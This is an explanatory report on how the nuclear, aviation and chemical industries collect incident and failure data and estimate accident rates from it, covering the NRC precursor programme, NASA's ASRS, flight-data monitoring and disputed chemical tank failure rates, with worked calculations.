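The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) records that operators submitted 165 reports in 2024. Screening removed 141 of them, and analysis of the other 24 found nine precursors. An inspection revealed a tenth, a generator failure at the Waterford plant in Louisiana for which the operator had not issued an event report. Inspectors are needed partly because a legal duty to report does not bring every precursor to light.

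The plant models also need failure rates for pumps, valves and generators. Idaho National Laboratory compiles industry averages for the NRC, and published a standard set in 2007 as NUREG/CR-6928. The laboratory separates generators that fail to start from those that start and then fail to run, because the relevant exposure is the number of attempted starts for the first and hours of running for the second.

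Much of the underlying data comes from a database owned by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. An accident at one plant could lead to new restrictions on all of them, so every utility had a reason to care about the worst operator. INPO sends teams, including staff from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with their rivals', and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO keeps the grades and inspection reports confidential, which probably makes plant staff more candid, but outsiders can't check whether the grades are fair or whether poor performers improve. The NRC also tightened its own rules in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's later improvement was due to INPO.

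Common-cause failures are so rare that even the large American fleet supplies little data on some of them. Regulators and research bodies in several countries therefore pool their records through the International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange, under the Nuclear Energy Agency in Paris. They share the causes of failures as well as the counts, because a failure at a foreign plant is relevant only if the same thing could happen at their own plants.

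The NRC still runs the precursor programme and published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026. The NRC inspector general's 2025 *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Operating Experience* found that inspectors effectively used past experience with emergency generators. It also found that the NRC should update its guidance and assess how well its wider programme for learning from experience was working.

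### A precursor calculation

The following example is illustrative. A plant normally has a core-damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year. One of its emergency generators breaks, and nobody notices for 30 days. With the generator out of action, the plant model gives a frequency of 1.2 in 10,000 per year. The increase in the probability of core damage is the difference between the two frequencies, multiplied by the fraction of a year that the fault lasted:

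$$\Delta P = (1.2\times10^{-4} - 1.0\times10^{-5}) \times \frac{30}{365} \approx 9.0 \times 10^{-6}$$

This is about 9 in a million. The plant would have passed the precursor threshold of 1 in a million after just over three days. In the scheme that the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes, 9 in a million is "white", the second lowest of four colours. If the fault had lasted 93 days, the result would have been 28 in a million, or "yellow".

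Real cases are similar. In 2024 a generator at the North Anna plant in Virginia had a fault that lasted 93 days, and the NRC rated the fault white. That rating means the fault added less than 10 in a million to the chance of core damage over those 93 days, so it must have raised the core-damage frequency by less than about 4 in 100,000 per year. North Anna therefore seems to depend less on a single generator than the imaginary plant does.

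When an event actually begins a sequence that could lead to an accident, such as a loss of grid power, the analyst uses a different measure, the probability of core damage given that the event has happened. The threshold for a precursor then varies by plant. It is either 1 in a million or the plant's own probability of core damage after a standard bad shutdown, in which it loses its feedwater and its condenser, whichever is higher. This matters when comparing plants by their number of precursors, because an event can count at one plant while a higher-scoring event at another does not. In 2024 a loss of grid power at the South Texas plant scored 4 in a million and counted as a precursor. A transformer fire at Waterford scored 6 in a million but did not count, because Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million.

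Counting precursors also hides differences in severity. Two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. Some failures are counted twice. One faulty generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania produced two of the ten precursors for 2024, one for each reactor that relied on it. The NRC found no upward trend in precursors over the decade, but the 16 involving emergency generators in the last three years equalled the programme's highest three-year total.

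The estimates depend on the plant model, and the programme is meant to improve the models as well as use them. When an event shows that two systems can fail together, or that operators can recover from a failure the model treats as unrecoverable, analysts can correct the model. Lewis and colleagues doubted in 1978 that fires were a negligible risk, but the NRC said in 2024 that most of its models still left out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts have to use judgement to allow for them.

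### Comparing the estimates with the record

The NRC has also scored events from before the programme existed. It lists 36 that happened before the accident at Three Mile Island and had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. Their probabilities add up to about 0.95. On these figures, one would have expected roughly one core-damage accident by March 1979, which matches the number that occurred.

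The match is partly luck. More than two thirds of the total comes from two events, the Browns Ferry fire (0.4) and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California (0.3). The NRC says that the simple calculations it used until 1992 may have exaggerated the risk from some events, and that its early screening rules missed others. Still, the Reactor Safety Study did much worse. Its estimate of 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implied only a 2.5 percent chance of one within 500 reactor-years, a generous estimate of how long large American plants had run in total by then.

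Since Three Mile Island, the NRC has found 21 more events of this severity, with probabilities that add up to about 0.11. The latest was the corrosion of the reactor vessel's lid at Davis-Besse, found in 2002. That plant appears on the list seven times, more than any other, so its early warnings did not prevent later events.

Actual meltdowns give a more direct test, but they are rare and people disagree about how to count them. American reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years and the world's reactors for roughly 20,000. The table uses those round figures, with intervals calculated using the Jeffreys prior.

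| What counts | Core melts | Observed rate per reactor-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| American reactors: Three Mile Island | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 46,000 to 1 in 1,100 |
| World, by accident: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 2,500 |
| World, by reactor: three melted at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,800 |
| World, with three partial melts at Fermi 1 (US) and Saint-Laurent (France) | 8 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5,300 to 1 in 1,300 |

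The study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 is inside the first two intervals and outside the last two. The upper limit that the Electric Power Research Institute conceded, 1 in 5,000, is inside all four. So the observed record suggests that the study was too optimistic, perhaps by a factor of three to eight, and gives little support to the institute's view that it was probably pessimistic. (One tsunami disabled all three reactors at Fukushima, so counting them separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Counting them once, however, understates how often a reactor melts.)

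Defenders of the industry reply that much of this record is irrelevant to American plants today. Chernobyl had a design that no Western country used for power, Fukushima was poorly protected against a tsunami that its owner could have anticipated, and operators everywhere changed their training and equipment after Three Mile Island. All of this is true, and a rate for 2026 should probably be lower than the historical average. But every accident has some special feature that can be used to dismiss it afterwards. The reply would be more convincing if risk assessments had identified Fukushima as unusually dangerous before 2011.

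Another dispute is over how risk assessments account for human action. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that has long criticised the industry's safety record, objects that they assume far fewer mistakes by plant workers than operating experience shows. Lewis and colleagues had worried about the opposite error, because the Reactor Safety Study gave no credit for people's ability to adapt. Both mistakes and adaptability mattered at Davis-Besse in 1985, when an operator's mistake cut off the emergency water supply to both steam generators during a shutdown, and the crew then went out into the plant and restored it by hand. The NRC's estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of core damage in that event depends heavily on how likely the analysts thought the crew was to succeed.

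More years of safe operation will not confirm the estimates soon. Modern assessments often put a plant's core-damage frequency between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year. By the rule of three, confirming the lower figure from a clean record alone would take 300,000 reactor-years. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts the American fleet at 95 reactors, which would need more than 3,000 years. In 1978 the physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis committee, agreed that the method was useful but questioned whether it could ever justify high confidence that the risk of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. The precursor programme and the component data have often shown that particular parts of an estimate were wrong, but they can't show that the analysts have thought of every route to an accident.

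## How does aviation collect incidents, and which of its data yield rates?

In October 1974, an airline crew approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514, who had not received the warning, made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976.

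ASRS is one of four main sources of safety data in American aviation. They differ most in whether anyone knows the exposure.

| Source | What it contains | Is the exposure known? | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | Crashes and some serious incidents | Yes, from flights and hours flown | Finding causes; accident rates, though slowly |
| Confidential reports | Whatever crews, controllers and mechanics choose to send in | No | Finding hazards and learning why people made mistakes |
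| Flight-data monitoring | Measurements from every monitored flight | Yes | Rates of defined events, such as hard landings |
| Pooled analysis | Flight data, reports and radar tracks from many operators | Only for the flight data and radar | Finding problems too rare for one airline to notice |

### Investigating accidents

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, sets the basic rules for accident investigation. Investigators work to prevent future accidents and are not supposed to assign blame or liability. Wood (2026) notes in *NTSB Final Report* that they should publish a final report within twelve months where possible. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and is independent of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB can therefore name the FAA's decisions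 as a cause of an accident, but it can only recommend changes. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, uses NTSB investigations as one template for AI.

An accident is, roughly, an event during a flight in which someone dies or is badly hurt, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. Accidents are hard to hide, and airlines also report how much they fly, so accident rates are among the most trustworthy numbers in aviation. But fatal airline accidents are now so rare that their rate is hard to estimate precisely. If a country's airlines had two fatal accidents in 100 million flights, the Jeffreys prior would give a 95 percent interval of about 0.4 to 6.4 per 100 million. Flying could become twice as dangerous, and it could take the industry years to detect the change from crashes alone.

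Accidents are also a poor source of information about human error. Reynard, then director of ASRS, points out in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the crew often die, and that survivors who admit a mistake may face ruinous legal claims. Narrow escapes are far more common, and the people involved survive and are usually willing to talk if they won't lose their licence for it.

### Why NASA runs the reporting system

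The FAA first tried to collect incident reports itself. In May 1975 it launched a programme that offered a limited waiver of punishment to people who reported promptly. Reynard recalls that the aviation community had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the body that enforced the rules, despite its promises.

The FAA asked NASA to act as a go-between because NASA had no power to punish pilots and its researchers wanted data on human error. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA still provides most of its funding, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference.

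### What reporters are promised

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. Anyone involved in aviation can send NASA a report, on a form with a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify a point. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. Staff delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the account. According to Reynard, they also remove company names, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says they destroy the original report once they have finished with it.

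The legal protection has two parts. Use immunity restricts what the FAA can do with a report: the FAA may not ask NASA who filed it, and may not use the report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement action. Transactional immunity spares the reporter a penalty when the FAA learns of the same event in some other way. The FAA can still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

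1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person lacked the qualifications or competence for the job.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

If a pilot strays from an assigned altitude and a controller records it, the FAA can open a case from the controller's record, though it can't see the pilot's report. If it finds a violation, the pilot avoids the penalty by producing the stamped strip. The finding still stands, and under the third condition it rules out another waiver for five years.

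Neither form of protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing the names. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme instead of the penalty waiver.

The FAA narrowed the original, more lenient waiver in July 1979 after a dispute over whether reporters needed one at all. Reynard thinks keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. He also thinks a system like ASRS could perhaps start without waiving penalties, but would need use immunity. The FAA says nobody has breached confidentiality since NASA took over, and this record probably matters more to a pilot who is nervous about reporting than the wording of the rules.

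### What two million reports cannot show

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, but dividing that total by hours flown does not give a meaningful rate of mistakes.

The FAA says in its guide to the database that ASRS data should generally not be used "to determine distributions or trends". As in hospitals, many events go unreported, and the incentive to file differs by occupation. A pilot who fears a penalty has a strong reason to report, while one who made a harmless mistake that nobody saw may not bother. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the 8,846 reports and controllers filed 266, but these counts don't show how often each group has problems.

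Trends in report counts are also an unreliable guide to risk. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, 39 percent fewer in the year the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Part of the increase since the 1970s may come from online filing and from reports that some airlines forward from their internal schemes.

The public database is a further selection, because analysts choose which reports to process fully and enter. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that it does not verify reports, and Reynard explains that analysts may not check a story with anyone except the person who sent it in. To de-identify reports, staff also removed the aircraft's make and model until 1995, so researchers could not compare aircraft types even if they knew how much each had flown.

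The reports can still establish a minimum number of incidents. ASRS received 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude between 1988 and 1994, and the programme concluded that at least that many had occurred (quoted in doc.surf's encyclopaedia entry *Aviation Safety Reporting System*). This assumes that the reports were true and that staff had merged duplicates. Even so, a minimum of nearly 5,000 a year may be enough to show that a problem deserves attention.

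A single report is often enough to prompt a correction. In 2023 ASRS warned the FAA about the holding pattern (the loop that waiting aircraft fly) at a navigation beacon. The FAA found that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the pattern, and began correcting the charts. It could do this without knowing how often pilots had turned the wrong way. NASA has issued more than 8,150 such alerts, about one for every 280 reports, but relies on other organisations to act on them.

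### Asking a sample of pilots

NASA also tried to measure rates by choosing which pilots to survey. From April 2001 to December 2004, interviewers telephoned pilots and asked how often they had experienced particular events and how much they had flown. A random sample would have avoided the main weakness of voluntary reports, and the answers about flying would have supplied the exposure data needed to calculate rates.

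The survey failed for mostly practical reasons. In *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), an expert committee of the National Academies advised against using the public data for rates or trends. Many of the figures for events, hours and flights were implausibly high. The airline sample contained too many pilots of wide-body aircraft, and some questions asked for facts that a pilot could only have learned from analysis after the flight. To protect anonymity, NASA had also grouped the hours and flights into broad bands before publication, which made the rates less certain. The committee still thought that a well-run survey could produce valid rates, and argued that NASA should have solved the anonymity problem at the design stage. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was somewhat less critical. The full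 title of its report *Aviation Safety* (2009) calls the project's design appropriate but says that sampling and other issues complicate the analysis.

### Flight data

Machines are better than people at this sort of counting. According to the FAA's guide to ASRS, even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data.

In flight-data monitoring, an airline downloads measurements from routine flights, such as speed, height and rate of descent. Software compares them with preset limits and flags each flight that exceeds one. The recorders also run on flights where nothing goes wrong, so the data include the exposure needed to calculate a rate. Suppose an airline monitors 40,000 landings and finds 120 unstable approaches, in which the aircraft was too fast, too high or descending too steeply close to the runway. The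 rate is 3 per 1,000 landings, with a 95 percent interval of about 2.5 to 3.6. The airline could detect a doubling of that rate within months.

The rate will jump if the airline tightens its limits, for instance by flagging approaches that are 15 knots too fast instead of 20. The measurements also don't explain why a crew came in too fast. A controller may have kept them high too long, and an analyst might only learn that from a pilot's report. American airlines take part voluntarily, and FAA rules generally prevent the agency from using the data to punish them or their crews, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

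An unstable approach is still a long way from a crash. To get from one to the other, an analyst needs a second probability:

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{unstable approach}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{unstable approach})$$

This covers only crashes that follow an unstable approach. Flight data can supply the first term on the right. The second has to come from accident records, which are sparse, or from a model like those the NRC uses for reactors. Halving the airline's unstable approaches halves its risk from them only if the remaining ones are no more dangerous on average than those eliminated. New training might stop careful crews from making small errors but have no effect on the few who make large ones.

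### Pooling the data and choosing what to fix

The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) combines flight data and reports from many airlines with radar tracks and other records, to find patterns that a single airline might mistake for bad luck. If twenty airlines each encounter a problem twice a year, for example, there are 40 cases to study. An airline can also compare its own rate of unstable approaches with the industry's.

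Pooling doesn't repair the weaknesses of the original data. In *Business Rules*, a notice on the ASIAS website, FAA declines to certify the accuracy of the ASRS reports it holds. Airlines' internal reporting schemes, known as Aviation Safety Action Programs, also produce several reports about the same event. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026) counted 760 reports from its members in the first half of the year, describing 432 events. "Sole-source" reports, which cover events the authorities would not otherwise have known about, made up 703 of the 760, but nobody knows how many events still go unreported.

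The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, uses these sources to choose safety measures. It began work in the late 1990s with the aim of cutting the fatality risk on American airlines by 80 percent in ten years. One common way to define that risk is

$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_i$$

where $N$ is the number of flights and $f_i$ is the share of the people on board who died in accident $i$. A crash that kills everyone counts as 1 and a crash that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25, regardless of the size of the aircraft. The result is the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight.

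To rank possible measures, the team's analysts go back through past accidents and judge how likely each measure would have been to prevent them. Suppose there were ten accidents that killed everyone on board, and in three of them the crew flew a working aircraft into the ground, as on TWA 514. If analysts think that a terrain warning system would have prevented such an accident 90 percent of the time, and airlines have fitted it to 80 percent of the fleet, the estimated reduction in fatality risk is

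$$\frac{3 \times 0.9 \times 0.8}{10} = 21.6\%$$

This is a sensible way to set priorities, but the 90 percent figure is a judgement. The sum of such estimates is a predicted improvement, which someone then has to compare with the accident record.

The record improved greatly over the decade, but it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the team. The team set its goal after a run of deadly crashes, including two in 1996, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, that killed 340 people. Some decline was therefore likely even if nobody had done anything. The FAA might also have required better terrain warnings without the team, since earlier crashes had already shown the need for them. Fatal accidents are also so few that any estimate of the reduction is imprecise. If they fell from ten in one decade to two in the next, with the same number of flights, the apparent reduction would be 80 percent,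 but the 95 percent interval would run from about 6 to 98 percent.

ASRS has the same difficulty proving its worth. Reynard thinks it reasonable to say the system has saved lives, but concedes that nobody can document an accident that didn't happen. The case for these programmes therefore rests mainly on particular hazards that they found and somebody then fixed.

### The collision near Washington

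On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport near Washington collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Skores reported for CNN that it was the deadliest American commercial aviation accident in more than 20 years.

The NTSB set up 13 groups to investigate the DCA collision between a helicopter and a jet, and agreed its findings two days before the first anniversary, according to Francis (2026) in *Preventing the Next Tragedy*. It concluded that the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed its helicopter routes and the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision near the airport, according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses DCA Collision* (2026). The NTSB also blamed air traffic control's overreliance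 on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. Investigators told the board that the helicopter's crew thought they could see the jet but were looking at a different aircraft, according to the broadcaster KTVZ.

Records of close passes between helicopters and airliners near the airport already existed. The FAA's count of near midair collisions would have been a weak guide because it depends on voluntary reports, which the Bureau of Transportation Statistics warns may not be representative. Pilots must report certain collision-avoidance alerts to the NTSB, but the equipment does not issue commands to climb or descend near the ground, where these two aircraft were. Radar tracks are better evidence because they include flights that passed at a safe distance, so close passes can be measured as a share of all the times a helicopter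 and an airliner were in the area together.

National accident rates would have given little warning. If one airport handles 1 percent of all flights and each of them is 20 times as dangerous as a flight elsewhere, the extra danger raises the national rate by only 19 percent, and accidents are so rare that nobody would notice the difference. To find such a danger, somebody has to analyze the data by airport and route. The NTSB (2026) found that neither the FAA nor the Army had shared and analyzed data proactively enough to identify the danger.

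People had identified the hazard and recommended changes before this crash, although the important warning is easier to pick out now than it was when the FAA had the whole country's airspace to watch. The NTSB has since made 50 more recommendations, but it has no more power to enforce them than it had before the accident. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* records that 33 of them went to the FAA and eight to the Army.

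## Why are the chemical industry's failure figures less certain?

Analysts can add up flights or reactor-years because each means roughly the same thing everywhere. Chemical sites range from a waterworks with one tank of chlorine to a refinery with hundreds of vessels and many kilometres of pipe (AI systems are at least as varied). Accidents happen often enough to count, but nobody has a full list of the tanks, pipes and hoses where they could have happened. Many risk assessments therefore still use failure rates from the 1970s and 1980s, and nobody can find the original data for some of those rates.

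### What the records contain

The closest American counterpart to the NTSB is the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which Congress created in 1990. It has fewer than 50 employees and has issued more than 1,000 recommendations, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, mainly check whether a company broke the rules, while the CSB looks for causes. After a toxic release killed a worker at DuPont's Belle plant in 2010, the board blamed poor planning, poor communication and deferred maintenance. But it investigates only a small selection of serious accidents, so its cases can't show how often such accidents occur.

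The EPA has broader records. Under its Risk Management Program, sites that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must file a five-year history of accidents that caused deaths, injuries, evacuations or significant damage. The agency knows which sites have to file, so an analyst can calculate accidents per site per year. However, the rate counts a year at a waterworks as the same amount of exposure as a year at a refinery.

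European governments report major accidents to eMARS, a European Commission database set up under the Seveso rules on industrial hazards. The threshold for reporting is high. Of the 998 British chemical accidents available to Bellamy, Lisbona and colleagues (2012) for *The major accident failure rates project*, only 23 were reportable to eMARS. Such a database is useful for studying causes, but it leaves out most of the lesser failures that could help estimate a failure rate.

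Oil companies pool their maintenance records in a project called OREDA. It can produce failure rates because the companies record how many pumps and valves they have and how long each has run, as well as the failures. Most of this equipment is on offshore platforms. The risk consultancy DNV (2021) notes that assessments of onshore gas installations have usually relied on offshore data, despite important differences in space and environment. Nine European gas network operators have since pooled their own records to provide onshore data.

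### Two failures in a million years

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises local authorities on whether to allow building near hazardous plants. Its inspectors normally assume that a pressurised tank has a 2 in a million chance per year of catastrophic failure. The figure dates from work on chlorine plants in the early 1980s, but HSE also uses it as a starting point for tanks holding other substances. *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (CEMHD5, 2017), an HSE guide, cites a confidential paper for the figure. The guide also gives 4 in a million as a median and 6 in a million as an upper value, so the normal assumption is the lowest of the three.

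HSE has checked the figure against a 1983 survey of tanks of liquefied petroleum gas, which found no catastrophic failures in 280,000 vessel-years. The guide takes this to mean a rate below 2.5 in a million. That limit matches the rate at which a clean record would have had an even chance of occurring:

$$\frac{\ln 2}{280{,}000} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-6}$$

At 95 percent confidence, the rule of three gives a much higher upper limit of 10.7 in a million. HSE later extended the record to 1992 by assuming that there had still been no failures. This lowered its own limit to 0.94 in a million and would lower the 95 percent limit to about 4 in a million. So the survey is consistent with a rate of 2 in a million but can't confirm it. Also, 95 percent of the tanks held less than a tonne, and HSE accepts that larger ones may fail at a different rate.

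The estimates in the guide's bibliography vary widely. A 1994 study of gas tanks put the rate of catastrophic failure at 0.027 in a million per year, and a 1989 American handbook put it at 95 in a million for pressure vessels, about 3,500 times as high. Some of the gap must come from differences in the vessels and in what counts as catastrophic. Another discrepancy looks like a copying error. The bibliography lists rates from a 1972 textbook, Green and Bourne's *Reliability Technology*, of 3 per million hours for ordinary vessels and 0.3 for those built to a high standard. It lists the same two numbers from a 1986 textbook, but per million years. That makes the 1986 rates 8,760 times lower, so someone probably miscopied the unit, either in the later book or in HSE's list.

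DNV also came across Green and Bourne's textbook when it tried to find the origin of a figure in its own guidelines, a rate of 4 ruptures per million hours for the hoses that load and unload tankers. *Searching for the source of a hose leak frequency*, DNV's paper, traces the figure from an official Dutch manual of 2009 to a manual of 1999, then to a 1981 study of plants near Rotterdam, and then to the textbook and a 1971 magazine article. The textbook gave no source, and the article was about the reliability of a domestic washing machine. Neither gave the number of hoses observed or the number that failed. The Dutch rate for smaller leaks was assumed to be ten times the rupture rate.

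Two reviews in 2006 judged HSE's vessel rates sound. A later British-Dutch project, described by Bellamy and colleagues, nevertheless started from the view that the rates used in both countries were out of date and of uncertain origin. Its researchers could identify and count failures but not the equipment that might have failed. At 20 Dutch and 12 British sites, the companies' safety reports were a reasonable guide to pressure vessels but not to pipework. The Dutch team could count spherical tanks quite reliably on Google Earth but could only roughly estimate the length of pipe.

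Bellamy and colleagues proposed building a proper database over about ten years, partly by getting equipment counts directly from companies, as Britain already did for offshore leaks. Even with a complete count, it would take time to estimate the rates of rare failures. To show from a failure-free record alone that the rate is no higher than 2 per million vessel-years, analysts would need 1.5 million vessel-years of data, or 150 years of records from 10,000 tanks. In 2017 HSE's guide still used the old figure.

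### From a failure rate to a safety distance

Suppose a plant has $n$ tanks, each with a failure rate $f$, and $q(d)$ is the chance that a failure kills someone who is always at distance $d$. That person's yearly risk is

$$R(d) = n \times f \times q(d)$$

The Dutch risk limit for new installations is 1 in a million per year. In an invented example, a site has ten tanks, and $q$ is 10 percent at 500 metres and halves with every further 200 metres. At 2 failures per million tank-years, the yearly risk is 2 in a million at 500 metres and falls to the limit at 700 metres, so planners would keep new houses at least 700 metres away.

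HSE's upper value of 6 in a million would move the boundary to about 1,020 metres, and the American handbook's 95 in a million to about 1,810 metres. With the lowest estimate, 0.027 in a million, the risk would be below the limit even beside the tanks. The choice between published rates can therefore decide whether a neighbourhood is built, though a threefold error in the rate changes the boundary's distance by much less than a factor of three.

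### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Between 1998 and 2001, seven experienced European teams, including HSE and DNV, assessed the same ammonia storage site in a project called ASSURANCE. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares their results. All seven teams received the same documents and could question the plant's staff. Six estimated probabilities, and the seventh counted how many independent faults would have to coincide to cause each accident.

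In the first round, the six teams' estimates for some events differed by a factor of more than 10,000. The organisers traced part of the disagreement to the teams' different assumptions about the plant, and asked them to recalculate using the same values for inputs such as pipe lengths and the number of deliveries.

| Event | First round, per million years | Highest ÷ lowest | Second round, per million years | Highest ÷ lowest |
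|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 0.02 to 400 | 20,000 | 0.8 to 4.6 | 6 |
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 0.15 to 3,700 | 25,000 | 0.15 to 2,100 | 14,000 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 to 5,800 | 1,400 | 13 to 8,000 | 600 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 0.01 to 1 | 100 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 50 |
| Truck tank ruptures | 0.0015 to 0.23 | 150 | 0.0015 to 4.7 | 3,100 |

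The teams' estimates for the pipe differed mostly because they assumed different lengths and different hours of use. One team considered 10 metres of pipe, and others considered 800 or 900. Once they all assumed 10 metres and 8,000 hours a year, the highest estimate was only six times the lowest.

For the truck unloading arm, however, one team split the event into four causes and found general data for only one, the arm breaking. It had to guess how often a truck would move during unloading or a worker would connect a flange badly, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team's estimate, the highest would have been 40 times the lowest. The team wasn't necessarily wrong, because the other teams' general figures may not have covered these causes.

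Lauridsen and colleagues treat this event as the one exception to a general improvement, but the estimates they report for the truck tank also moved further apart. One team raised its estimate more than 600-fold in the second round. Teams also disagreed because they chose different data. For the refrigerated tank, two teams used the same source but took figures from it that differed by a factor of 50.

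The teams also disagreed about consequences. For a ship's tank rupturing in calm weather, their estimates of how far the ammonia would spread at a potentially lethal concentration ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. The estimates differed mainly because nobody knew how much ammonia would evaporate after spilling onto water, and the teams' assumptions ranged from 8 to 60 percent.

The safety distances differed less than the failure rates. Among the five teams with comparable results, the average distance to the 1-in-a-million boundary ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, so the largest circle had about four times the area of the smallest. For the less strict limit of 1 in 100,000, whose boundary is closer to the plant, the distances ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres.

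Lauridsen and colleagues found more agreement about which events were most and least likely. In the first round, all six teams that used probabilities ranked the rupture of a truck tank as the least likely of the common events. That agreement would reassure a manager who only wants to know which hazards to tackle first, but after the second round, the team that raised its estimate ranked the same event fourth most likely of eleven.

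To agree, the teams needed the same definition of each event and the same understanding of the exposure, as well as the same data. Even then, agreement would not have shown that they were right, because two assessments that use the same old figure will agree even if it's wrong. The teams' shared sources included the 1981 Rotterdam study from the hose story. An assessor's margin of error may also be too narrow to reveal a mistake. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise in which each team's stated error range was much narrower than the differences between teams. The Lewis committee had found the same overconfidence in the Reactor Safety Study.

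The exercise is more than twenty years old, and standard methods have probably reduced such disagreements since. Dutch assessors, for example, must use a specified manual. This makes two assessments of the same site easier to compare, but the figures in the manual still have to be based on data. When RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, needed failure rates for above-ground gas pipes, the Dutch industry's data contained no relevant leaks or ruptures, so it used rates from European transmission pipelines.

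### Counting smaller leaks

A company can learn more quickly from its own minor leaks than from national data on burst tanks. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. The Chemical Safety Board found that managers had been reassured by a low rate of personal injuries, which was a poor indicator of the danger of an explosion. On the board's recommendation, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard set of indicators, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010.

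The standard has four tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious uncontrolled releases, defined by the harm they cause or the amount that escapes in an hour. Tier 2 covers smaller releases. Tier 3 covers events that put demands on the safety systems, such as a process going beyond its safe limits, and Tier 4 covers weaknesses in management, such as overdue inspections. Companies use the first two tiers to compare themselves with others, and the rate for each is

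$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{number of events}}{\text{hours worked}} \times 200{,}000$$

Hours worked by both employees and contractors count, and 100 full-time workers work about 200,000 hours in a year. A refinery with two Tier 1 events and ten Tier 2 events in 3 million hours would have a Tier 1 rate of 0.13 and a Tier 2 rate of 0.67 per 200,000 hours.

Companies already record hours worked for their injury statistics, so this denominator is easy to obtain. But pipes can leak when no one is working near them. If the refinery automated its control rooms and halved its working hours, both rates would double even if the number of leaks stayed the same. A long maintenance shutdown would lower the rates, because thousands of contractors would add to the hours worked. The rates are most useful for tracking one site whose staffing stays fairly steady. As with unstable approaches in aviation, estimating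 the probability of disaster would also require knowing how often a small leak becomes a large one, which depends on the substance and the plant.

### The Chemical Safety Board's budget

President Trump has proposed closing the CSB in six budget requests since 2017. The White House argues that the board, which costs about $14 million a year, duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. The board's defenders reply that those agencies look mainly for violations. One defender, the Chlorine Institute, a trade association of chlorine makers and distributors, told The Spokesman-Review that it was "deeply concerned" by the proposal.

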